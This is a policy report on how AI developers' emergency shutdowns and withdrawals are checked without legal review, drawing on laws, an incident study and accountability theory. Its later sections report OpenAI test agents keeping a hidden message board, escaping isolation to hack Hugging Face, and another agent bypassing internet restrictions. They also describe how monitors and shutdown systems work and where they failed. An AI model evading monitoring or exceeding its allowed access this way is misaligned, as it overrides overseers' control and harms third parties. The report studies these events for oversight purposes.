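# Non-legal checks on emergency shutdowns and withdrawals by AI developers

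## What developers can do in an emergency, and where legal review is missing

In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay and took it offline within a day because it had begun to produce racist and antisemitic output. Microsoft made this decision alone, without an order from a court or agency. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, put the interval at sixteen hours and note that few other products had come to depend on Tay by then, so removing it disrupted little for outsiders.

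The companies that build leading AI models have the same power over systems that far more people rely on. They mostly keep their models on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can switch a model off, take it off sale, restrict what it does or halt its training within hours. An emergency intervention is any such step that a developer takes quickly because it believes waiting is dangerous. A shutdown stops the model from answering anyone, temporarily or permanently. A withdrawal stops the public, or some customers, from getting the model from the developer, though it may still run elsewhere. A pause temporarily halts training, testing or internal use.

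A developer deciding whether to stop a model can make two kinds of mistake. A wrongful stop does more harm than it prevents, as when a hospital loses a tool it needs over a flaw that a simple filter would have contained. A missed stop is a failure to intervene when intervening would have prevented more harm than it caused. Wrongful stops are particularly hard to prove, because once the model is off nobody can see whether it would have done the damage the developer feared. A rule that only makes stopping harder will reduce wrongful stops but increase missed ones, so anyone judging it has to count both.

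### Five deployment corrections

Shutdown is the least targeted of several restrictions that a developer can place on a model after release. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, call these restrictions "deployment corrections" and sort them into five groups.

| Correction | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block particular people or groups, or cut off everyone except an approved list |
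| Frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts, of calls to outside software, of users, or of applications built on the model |
| Capability limits | Shorten the text the model can take in at once, filter dangerous outputs, end customers' ability to train the model further, limit how far it acts by itself |
| Use-case limits | Ban high-stakes applications, offer only narrower versions, cut off tools such as web browsing |
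| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut power to the machines, destroy the model, or bar its return until an independent review approves it |

Developers can combine these measures. In one hypothetical case, a company raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour, and users respond by building agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Journalists then find such agents running a destabilisation campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old hourly limit for everyone except customers it approved beforehand, such as emergency services, so all customers can still use the model. It lifts the limit some months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its tracking.

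In another scenario, the company shuts the model down for everyone. Attackers use a leaked rival model to write prompts that defeat its filters faster than engineers can patch them, and the model starts giving out instructions for making an airborne form of rabies. The company considers keeping approved customers online but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Whether a shutdown was excessive thus depends on whether a narrower correction would have worked, which outsiders can seldom judge without the developer's data. Some narrower corrections are also weaker than they look. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training a model on human feedback steers it away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability.

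O'Brien and colleagues are more worried that companies will hesitate to pull a model that many other products depend on. Microsoft pulled Tay in hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model that made things up, in three days, but hardly anything depended on either. A company whose model runs inside many other products risks breaking applications, losing customers to competitors and, in some industries, causing deaths if it withdraws the model. Greater dependence therefore makes an unnecessary withdrawal more harmful, as well as a failure to withdraw a dangerous model.

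### Where a developer's control ends

All five corrections depend on users reaching the model through the developer. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and O'Brien and colleagues regard the restrictions as largely unenforceable. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), considering what governments can do, reach the same view in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They find that preventing the use of weights becomes very hard once they are in public or malicious hands. Developers can also lose some control without publishing the weights. A business partner may hold a copy, and people who use the model through another company's application are harder to identify and block than direct customers.

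O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep control of access and to write contracts that permit deployment corrections. This is sensible preparation for an emergency, but it also means the customers most likely to complain about a shutdown or withdrawal may have already agreed to it.

A developer may also be unable to fully stop an agent that is already running. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a preprint by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, lists six points at which someone could interrupt a running agent: the model, the connections to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them and the power supply. The company that provides the model typically controls only the model and its servers. If it stops the model, instructions the model has already issued may still be carried out. The customer who deployed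 the agent can cut its access to a tool, but the program may retry or find another route. Cutting the power can corrupt the logs that investigators would need.

Stopping an agent at any of these points does not recall a message it has sent, reverse a payment or restore a record it has changed, so an hour's delay may do more harm with an agent than with a chatbot. This strengthens the case for acting early, on weak evidence, but doing so can also lead a developer to stop a model that was doing no harm.

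### What "no binding legal review" means

In a binding review, a court or other authority examines a decision and can overturn it or order a different one. A shutdown or withdrawal lacks binding review when no such body has to approve it beforehand and none is assigned to examine it afterwards, with a deadline and the power to order the model restored. The developer may still explain its decision, consult its board or invite outside experts. Such non-legal checks work through procedure, reputation, markets or politics, and the developer can disregard them if it accepts the consequences.

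Contract and general law still apply. A customer can sue a developer that cuts off a service it promised. American courts have gone further in antitrust cases and put technology companies under continuing conditions, which in the Google search litigation included conditions on access to search services. Perez also describes how such law applied when LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company that was collecting data from its site. hiQ won a preliminary injunction against the block, and an appeals court affirmed it twice. In November 2022, more than five years after the dispute began, the trial court upheld the terms in LinkedIn's user agreement that forbade the practice, and the parties then agreed to a permanent injunction against hiQ. LinkedIn won through contract and settlement, and no court ruled that it had a general right to exclude.

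A court can therefore make a firm let someone back in while a case runs. But LinkedIn was already operating its site, and the order only required it to admit one more visitor. A judge who ordered a developer to restart a model it considered dangerous would take on much more responsibility and be less able to check the danger. Five years is also a long time to wait for a final answer about a decision that takes hours, especially when the model may be obsolete within a year.

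Laws written specifically for AI do little to fill this gap. Perez surveyed forty instruments: statutes and regulations from the United States, the European Union, China, Korea and Vietnam, along with international principles, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding stop requirement, which Perez defines as a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, or a duty to build the capacity to halt into the system. They are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law apply to a system in operation; the others mostly target a service or its use. Developers' safety frameworks, also among the forty, promise at most to delay or withhold a model, and those promises have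 no legal force.

The ratio of seven to forty somewhat exaggerates the scarcity. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one entry gives seven out of 28. Perez also leaves out measures against individual users and laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving. Even so, most of the instruments that anyone would use in an emergency contain nothing binding about stopping.

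California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to notify the state of critical safety incidents. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. California allows fifteen days and New York seventy-two hours, but both shorten the period to twenty-four hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither state authorizes the office that receives the report to interrupt the model, or instructs it on what to do with the information. Because the incident triggers the duty to report, a developer that withdraws a model after one must report what the model did, but nobody in the state government is responsible for deciding whether the withdrawal was right.

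Under Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The United States has no equivalent AI statute. Its government used an export-control directive in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

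Reporting duties and powers to order a stop address missed stops by helping officials learn of a danger or make a reluctant company act. They do not address the hospital, business or research group that loses access when a developer stops a service voluntarily, perhaps too fast or too broadly. Perez reports that no instrument in the survey settles who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence, and a procedure for reviewing voluntary stops could hardly work without such a rule. However, the survey looked for requirements to stop and did not search directly for ways to challenge a stop. The closest provisions it found are in China's 2026 rules on human-like chatbots, which require providers to keep records when they limit or stop a service over a major security threat, and to notify users before a service ends. These requirements do not give users a way to appeal.

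### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create formal review of AI shutdowns, but only of those that the government orders. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving its own models (Politico, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*).

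The sponsor's text of 13 July would cover companies that offer outside customers an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. They would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a model's concealment from monitoring, loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

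A company under such an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill also directs the Secretary, when setting the technical requirements, to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez finds only one other proposal that considers the harm a shutdown could cause, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Perez criticizes the Kill Switch bill because it applies only after an incident is complete and sets neither a time limit on an order nor conditions for resuming service.

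The bill would change little for voluntary stops. It would give the company the right to seek reconsideration from the government and to challenge it in court, but a customer who lost access because the developer became alarmed would have no standing under it. As of Perez's version of 4 October 2026, Congress had not enacted the bill, which had gone no further than referral to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection.

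### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied past cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. The May 2026 edition held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classify the remaining 1,400 independently. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213 to analyse.

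In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Private decision, such as a developer's withdrawal | 76 |
| Order from an agency or the executive | 58 |
| Court order | 41 |
| Cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| Technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Private decisions, including the one on Tay, form the largest group, but they account for only about 6% of all the incidents, and some were made by organisations other than the developer. On these figures, harmful systems usually keep running, and when one does stop, the most likely cause is a company acting on its own.

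The figures are less certain than they look. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but they would often have agreed by chance because the right answer was usually "nothing". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was a modest 0.46, though kappa is known to understate agreement when one answer dominates. Perez settled the disagreements using rules fixed in advance and personal judgement, and rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, changing five. The fallback rule for contested cases favoured finding that something had stopped the system. Resolving those cases the other way would raise the share of incidents in which nothing did to about 86%.

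A second weakness is the definition of a stop. The coding rules exclude withdrawals made after the harm is complete. When a security robot knocked into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall docked its robots within days, but the study records no stop. Yet it counts Uber's suspension of self-driving tests in 2018, which came after a car had killed a pedestrian. The rule is evidently hard to apply consistently, and the total of 76 probably leaves out many withdrawals that an ordinary reader would call stops.

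The study also sorted the 972 incidents without a stop by whether one had been possible. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable but the technology or legal authority for it was missing. The hardest cases to classify were those where an operator could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so, which is the position of most AI developers. The two models put 273 of the 972 incidents in different categories. The unused stops were not necessarily missed opportunities, because the study did not assess whether using them would have done more good than harm.

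The database has almost no information about wrongful stops. It collects public reports of harm in which an AI system played a part, so it is unlikely to include stops that quietly averted a disaster or needless stops that hurt only the customers who lost the service.

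## How emergency power can be limited without law

A developer that withdraws a model may publish a statement, brief its board and face angry customers. Whether any of this limits what it does next time depends on who can demand an answer and what happens if the answer is poor. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, set out a test for this in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which he wrote about the European Union. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

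The explanation has to go to a particular forum, because nobody is in a position to press for more when a statement is addressed to everyone. Bovens therefore does not count transparency alone as accountability, although forums need the information it supplies. The actor must also feel obliged to answer, though the obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some think that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens holds that without possible consequences an actor is only supplying information. The consequences need not be legal; bad publicity can count. Nor does the body hearing the account have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who exposes waste usually cannot order a remedy, but parliament can take up the findings and put pressure on the minister.

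The test is fairly easy to apply to companies. A blog post announcing a withdrawal fails it because readers cannot question the company. A board passes if its directors get the facts, can question the managers and can remove the chief executive. An outside assessor who may question staff but not overrule them passes only if someone with leverage, such as a large investor, is likely to act on the findings.

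Customers may not count as a full forum. Bovens doubts that the clients of public agencies do, because they often have no way to judge the agency or impose sanctions. A company's customers can punish it by leaving, but most have no chance to question it first. Bovens would call this control, a category broader than accountability that includes financial incentives and direct orders, neither of which requires anyone to explain their actions. Fear of losing subscribers can change what a developer does, sometimes a great deal, without anyone having examined whether a stop was justified.

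### Credibility as a restraint

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, argue that politics now restrains American presidents far more than law does. Their book *The Executive Unbound* (2010) opens with the claim that "the legally constrained executive is now a historical curiosity", which Gene Healy quotes in a hostile review. They dismiss the more extreme fears of presidential power as "tyrannophobia". According to University of Chicago Magazine, their reason is that presidents must stay within what the public will accept to keep the credibility to govern.

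*The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) suggests that concern for their credibility may check presidents much more than Congress and the courts do. Posner and Vermeule think those branches monitor national security badly, because the president holds the information and each of several hundred legislators has a reason to leave oversight to the others. But presidents need people to believe them, because they need public support to get money and authority for their programmes. A president who is caught lying will find the next goal harder to reach.

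Distrust can also block action the public needs. In 1998 Bill Clinton ordered missile strikes on targets in Afghanistan and Sudan after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies. Three days earlier he had admitted on television to an affair he had denied, and opponents accused him of ordering the strikes to distract from it. Posner and Vermeule conclude that doubts about his honesty hampered his defence against terrorism, although the threat was real.

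The difficulty, as they see it, is that a president with bad motives can give the same speeches as one with good motives. Voters cannot tell the two apart by results either, at least not soon. If no attack follows a harsh security policy, voters cannot tell whether the policy worked, went further than necessary, or made no difference. Outsiders face the same problem after a developer shuts down a model and nothing bad happens.

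Posner and Vermeule's remedy is a costly signal, an act that would hurt a badly motivated leader more than a well-motivated one. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, put two prominent Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, in charge of the War and Navy departments. Both would see inside information and could raise the alarm if they thought strategy had strayed too far from the public interest, so a president with something to hide would have been foolish to appoint them. Harry Truman won support for his policy towards the Soviet Union partly through an alliance with Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator and former isolationist. In return, he had to consult the Republicans and give them some influence. Posner and Vermeule also consider independent commissions, more open decision-making and commitments to act with other countries. The main drawback in each case is that the president gives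 up some control.

The main objection to the theory is that law restrains presidents more than Posner and Vermeule allow. Legal scholars discussed this question in reviews of their book, including Huq's *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (2012). Critics point out that officials regularly comply with legal rules even when this means giving up policies that they and their supporters want. Much of what looks like political restraint also depends on law. Voters can remove a president because elections are held on fixed dates, and public support matters partly because Congress controls funding and can withhold it from a president the public no longer believes.

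Credibility also works slowly as a check. Posner and Vermeule list several presidents who deceived the public, including Dwight Eisenhower, who denied that American spy planes were flying over the Soviet Union. They accept that some got away with it in the short term, and in an emergency the short term may be all that matters.

### Acting first and answering afterwards

Oren Gross, a law professor writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, gives law a larger role. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he rejects two familiar ways of handling a crisis. One is to insist that ordinary law applies unchanged, which he considers naive or hypocritical because governments will do what they think necessary anyway. The other is to adjust the law to allow emergency measures, and he objects that the adjustments tend to outlive the emergency.

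He proposes that officials may break the law when they believe this is necessary to protect the public, provided they openly admit what they did. The law stays as it was and the act remains illegal. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to punish the official or approve the act. Approval can take the form of a statute protecting the official from lawsuits, a pardon, or re-election after a campaign in which the issue was prominent.

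Gross illustrates the idea with George Little, who commanded the USS Boston during hostilities with France. Congress had authorised the seizure of ships sailing to French ports, but President John Adams's order also covered ships sailing from them. Little helped to capture the Flying Fish, a Danish-flagged vessel sailing from a French port to a Danish one. In 1804 the Supreme Court upheld an award of damages against Little personally. It held that the president's instructions could not make the seizure lawful, though it did not doubt Little's motives. Congress reimbursed him in 1807.

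When Little seized the ship, he could not have known that Congress would reimburse him. In Gross's scheme, this uncertainty restrains officials, because someone who might have to pay damages or go to prison will break the law only when the stakes seem high enough to justify the risk. Andrew Jackson was fined $1,000 in New Orleans in 1815 after he ignored a court order and imprisoned the judge, and he waited 29 years for Congress to refund the money. Gross adds that having to give reasons later also limits what officials are willing to do.

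The most serious objection is that an official who may set aside the law can also set aside the duty to disclose, which leaves the public with nothing to judge. Gross acknowledges this in a footnote, and one of his own examples illustrates it. Thomas Jefferson believed that the Louisiana Purchase exceeded the federal government's constitutional powers, but he admitted it in a private letter rather than in public. Gross replies mostly by appealing to political culture. Where people have long respected their constitution, he expects officials to be uneasy about breaking it and the public to be wary of their excuses. That is plausible for some countries, but it relies more on hope about people's character than on any safeguard.

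Approval can also become routine. When American courts have awarded damages against federal officials for violating constitutional rights, the government has almost always paid. Gross accepts that this invites criticism but maintains that the underlying logic still holds. Even if it does, an official who can count on being reimbursed has little to fear from a damages award.

### From governments to companies

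Gross's scheme assumes that the person who used emergency power broke the law. Little had, so he would have to pay unless Congress stepped in. A developer that withdraws a model has usually broken no law, and its contracts may expressly allow the withdrawal, so by default it pays nothing.

A developer could reverse this by binding itself in advance, for example by promising credits to every customer who loses service in an emergency stop unless an outside panel later finds the stop justified. It would then face some of the uncertainty that Little faced. If the promise were only a published policy, the company could rewrite it after the first expensive stop. Putting it in customers' contracts would make it harder to escape, but would also make the check partly a legal one.

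Posner and Vermeule's account applies more easily to AI developers. Companies face no election, but they need customers to keep paying, employees to keep working and investors to keep supplying capital, and all three can leave without going to court. Developers also have the credibility problem. A company that wants to drop an unprofitable model can give much the same safety explanation as a company that has found a real danger. Refunding customers would make the claim more believable, because outsiders can learn very little about a company's motives from a stop that costs it almost nothing. Showing the evidence to an informed critic would also help, which is roughly what Roosevelt did with Stimson and Knox.

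The comparison with AI developers is still imperfect, mainly because of who can apply pressure. Posner and Vermeule define a well-motivated president as one who chooses what voters would choose if they knew what the president knows. An election at least gives a say to a large part of the population that the policy affects. Many of the people a dangerous model could hurt have never bought anything from its developer, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Customers can, but they lose the service when it stops, so their pressure alone will probably favour keeping models running.

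Customers also react at a bad time, while the service is down and often before the developer has worked out what went wrong. One attraction of Gross's scheme is that the legislature reviews the emergency later, when the pressure has passed and more of the facts are known.

Employees and investors may press for different decisions. Researchers who have seen the test results may object that a model is still running, while investors may worry about this quarter's revenue or about a disaster that would ruin the company. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, in which an organisation answers to several forums that want different information and apply different standards. He also warns that accumulating accountability arrangements can become dysfunctional. In a company, the group that can do the most damage soonest is likely to get its way, even if another group understands the danger better.

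### When a company's interest departs from society's

A simple model shows how such pressure can improve one decision and spoil another. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Let *p* be the probability that a suspected danger is real. If it is real and the model stays on, society suffers harm *H*, of which the developer bears *h*. If the model is stopped, society loses *C* whether or not the danger is real, and the developer bears *c* of that loss. Assume for now that stopping the model averts all the harm. The expected harm averted is then *p* × *H*, so society gains from stopping the model when *p* exceeds *C/H*. A developer that considers only its own losses stops it when *p* exceeds *c/h*.

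The two thresholds coincide only when the developer bears the same fraction of the harm as of the losses from stopping. That fraction can be tiny, because a developer that bears 1% of each will make the same choice as one that bears all of both.

Two hypothetical products each have a 10% chance that the danger is real. The first is a flagship chatbot that earns its developer a lot of money but that users could replace fairly easily. The second is a specialist tool that earns little, but hospitals have built their work around it.

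| | Flagship chatbot | Specialist tool |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm if the danger is real (*H*) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Developer's share of the harm (*h*) | 50 | 100 |
| Total cost of stopping (*C*) | 20 | 200 |
| Developer's share of the cost (*c*) | 10 | 5 |
| Society gains from a stop when *p* exceeds | 2% | 20% |
| Developer stops when *p* exceeds | 20% | 5% |
| Result when *p* is 10% | Missed stop | Wrongful stop |
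| Developer's threshold after a backlash adds 15 to *c* | 50% | 20% |

Stopping the chatbot would avert an expected harm to society of 100 and cause a loss of 20, so society would be better off with it stopped. The developer would avoid an expected loss of 5 but lose 10, so it leaves the chatbot running. Withdrawing the specialist tool would also avert an expected harm to society of 100, but would cause a loss of 200. The developer still withdraws the tool, because doing so avoids an expected loss of 10 for the company and causes it a loss of 5.

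Now suppose that any stop provokes a user backlash that costs the developer another 15, and that this money goes to competitors. *C* then stays the same, though the developer's own cost may now exceed it. The developer of the specialist tool faces a cost of 20 and a threshold of 20%, the same as society's. At 10% it leaves the tool on, so the backlash has prevented a wrongful stop.

For the chatbot, the same backlash raises the developer's cost to 25 and its threshold to 50%. The developer was already failing to stop the chatbot at a 10% chance of danger. It would now keep the chatbot running until the danger was more likely than not, although society would want it shut off at any chance above 2%.

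The backlash does this because it falls on every stop equally. A forum in Bovens's sense could do better, since it can ask what the developer knew. Suppose it imposed the penalty of 15 only when the evidence at the time put *p* below *C/H*. The specialist tool's developer would still face the penalty for stopping, so it would leave the tool on. The chatbot's developer would face no penalty, so its threshold would stay at 20%.

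The forum would have to judge each stop by the evidence for it and ignore the outcome. When the danger is 10% likely, nine out of ten stops will turn out to have been unnecessary, even if stopping was justified. A forum that punished every false alarm would therefore punish most of the justified chatbot stops. But the forum would need access to the evidence, which the developer usually holds.

Even if justified stops went unpunished, the developer would still leave the chatbot running at 10%. It would stop there only if *c* fell below 5 or *h* rose above 100. Customers would lower *c* enough if they accepted a well-explained interruption, and employees or investors would raise *h* enough if they were prepared to abandon the company after a preventable disaster.

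All these figures assume that a stop averts the whole harm, but often it will not, because copies of the model may be running elsewhere or an agent may already have sent its instructions. If a stop averts only half the harm, every threshold in the table doubles. Society would then want the chatbot shut down above 4%, while its developer would wait for 40% even without a backlash. The figures also compare stopping only with doing nothing. If a filter would remove most of the danger with little disruption, the benefit of a full shutdown is only the additional harm it would avert, which may be very little.

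## Who inside the company may order a stop

Stopping a model usually takes several people. One notices a sign of trouble, and another checks whether it is real and reports it to someone with authority, who decides what to do and has engineers carry it out. A justified stop can fail at any of these steps, and a careless check can lead to an unjustified one. Most of this happens before customers, investors or officials know there is a decision to make.

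### From alert to action

O'Brien and colleagues borrow their procedure from cybersecurity, and much of it takes place before any incident. The developer works out how its model might cause a catastrophe and sets triggers, which are evidence or events that should prompt it to intervene. It then writes a response plan that lists the decisions each team is responsible for. In one example, the developer fears its model will make biological weapons easier to design. The trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes similar skill to design. Managers then hold an emergency meeting and restrict the model to safety-critical customers, while everyone else goes back to the previous generation.

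A trigger fixed in advance is harder to dismiss once it is met and everyone can see what the company will lose by stopping. But it only covers dangers that somebody foresaw, so O'Brien and colleagues want staff to be able to order a correction by hand even when the evidence meets none of the thresholds.

Once a model is in use, analysts sort alerts into real incidents, approved activities that look like incidents (such as a security test) and false alarms. Too many false alarms wear the analysts out. Analysts report real incidents to the head of the security operations centre, which is typically staffed around the clock, and the head reports them to the chief information security officer. The plan should also specify who decides if that officer cannot be reached.

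O'Brien and colleagues favour automation where a human would be too slow, and expect developers to need human judgement where the danger is unfamiliar or the right response is unclear. They do not recommend a particular division of authority between people and machines. A filter has to block instructions for making a pathogen before the user sees them, because nobody can take them back afterwards. Theft of the model's weights also has to be blocked before it happens, for the same reason.

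### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

In July 2026, OpenAI learned how an internal warning can fail to reach senior staff. During internal tests of hacking ability, AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to May, when agents began leaving each other messages on a shared server. Late that month, one internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access.

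The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July. The leaders who handled the failure did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Their staff rebuilt the server, which incidentally wiped the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. Somebody had detected the problem in time, but the information did not reach the people who could act on it.

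OpenAI has since tightened the procedure. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even when these targets are met, an hour can pass between detection and the pause.

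The rule makes a pause the default when reviewers are unsure. That is sensible for research, where a needless pause mostly wastes the developer's time and computing power, but it would be much harsher for a model that hospitals depend on. The monitoring covers training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

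Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July activity through the expanded system, the security team received an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. The agents had breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point. This result is encouraging, though a replay is a fairly easy test for a company that already knows what went wrong.

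OpenAI's end goal for severe cases is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures". In a letter to two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, it said its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities" (quoted in Reuters, *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates the letter to 2 September, but Casar's reply of that day dates it to 31 August. In the reply, Casar (2026) complains that OpenAI let the evaluations continue both times its security systems flagged suspicious activity, on 27 June and 5 July.

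### The September failure

On 20 September, soon after the new procedure was introduced, an agent in a training run got past the internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and a human reviewer began looking at it three minutes later. But the run continued until staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If the thirty-minute rule applied to this alert, the run should have stopped within about 45 minutes of the breach.

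According to OpenAI, the automatic stop it had expected did not happen, and people were then unsure whether they ought to end the run. Apparently some staff took the lack of an automatic stop to mean that none was necessary. People who expect a machine to stop dangerous runs may hesitate when it doesn't, which is a serious problem for autonomous shutdown. The response plan therefore has to name the person who acts when the automatic stop fails.

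In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that gives every research job an identifier. The software that runs the model has to check with Control Room before producing output, and once a job loses its authorisation, its output stops within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that if Control Room itself goes down, the system refuses all requests. That is tolerable in a research cluster, but with a released model, a fault in the safety system would cut off every customer. OpenAI has separate means of taking released models down.

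The monitor, itself an AI model, can also send Control Room the order to stop, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Part of the autonomous shutdown plan is therefore already in place for research. But the 35 seconds it takes to stop a model begin only after a person or the monitor decides to intervene, and in September making that decision seems to have taken up a large part of the delay.

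The scope of OpenAI's two interventions also changed in opposite directions. In July, OpenAI first paused work in its research clusters wherever a frontier model could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then examined the jobs one by one and let some resume. In September, it first stopped only the affected run. It later extended the pause to all training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools, as India.com reported in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*.

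Stopping one run is the narrowest measure, and it is adequate only if the fault is confined to that run. In this case the fault extended further. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI's later analysis found other agents that had reached outside services by similar routes. When the cause is unknown and a short pause would do little harm, it is probably better to start with a broad restriction and narrow it as engineers learn more.

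### What the safety frameworks cover

Alert procedures deal with particular events. Larger decisions, such as whether to train or release a model at all, fall under a developer's frontier safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards and when the developer will delay or halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main triggers, the High and Critical levels. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

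The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards. It can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protection, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Since the July incident, OpenAI has also required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a board committee may oversee these decisions.

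For released models, the wording of OpenAI's two triggers fits Perez's finding that such frameworks commit companies to delay or withholding at most, not a halt. The High rule applies before release. After release, OpenAI commits to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges, which could lead to withdrawal but does not require it.

The finding looks too strong for models still in development. If a model crosses the Critical threshold during training and the safeguards are missing, OpenAI can hardly comply with its policy without pausing. After the July incident, safety experts argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that the models involved may have reached a level at which OpenAI's own rules required a temporary pause in their development.

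Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The rationale is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. But a pause now depends on Anthropic's lead as well as on the danger, and no developer has a significant lead in a close race.

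OpenAI went further than a strict reading of its framework required when it paused some work on Astra, a model it was then developing. On 7 August 2026 the company concluded from preliminary tests that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, which means, roughly, that a model can find unknown flaws in secure systems or attack well-defended targets with little human help. OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical, and Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but the company paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

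The measure was fairly narrow, since work that met the requirements could go on. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to more secure systems. Separately, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not continue blocked work until it met the requirements, however long that took.

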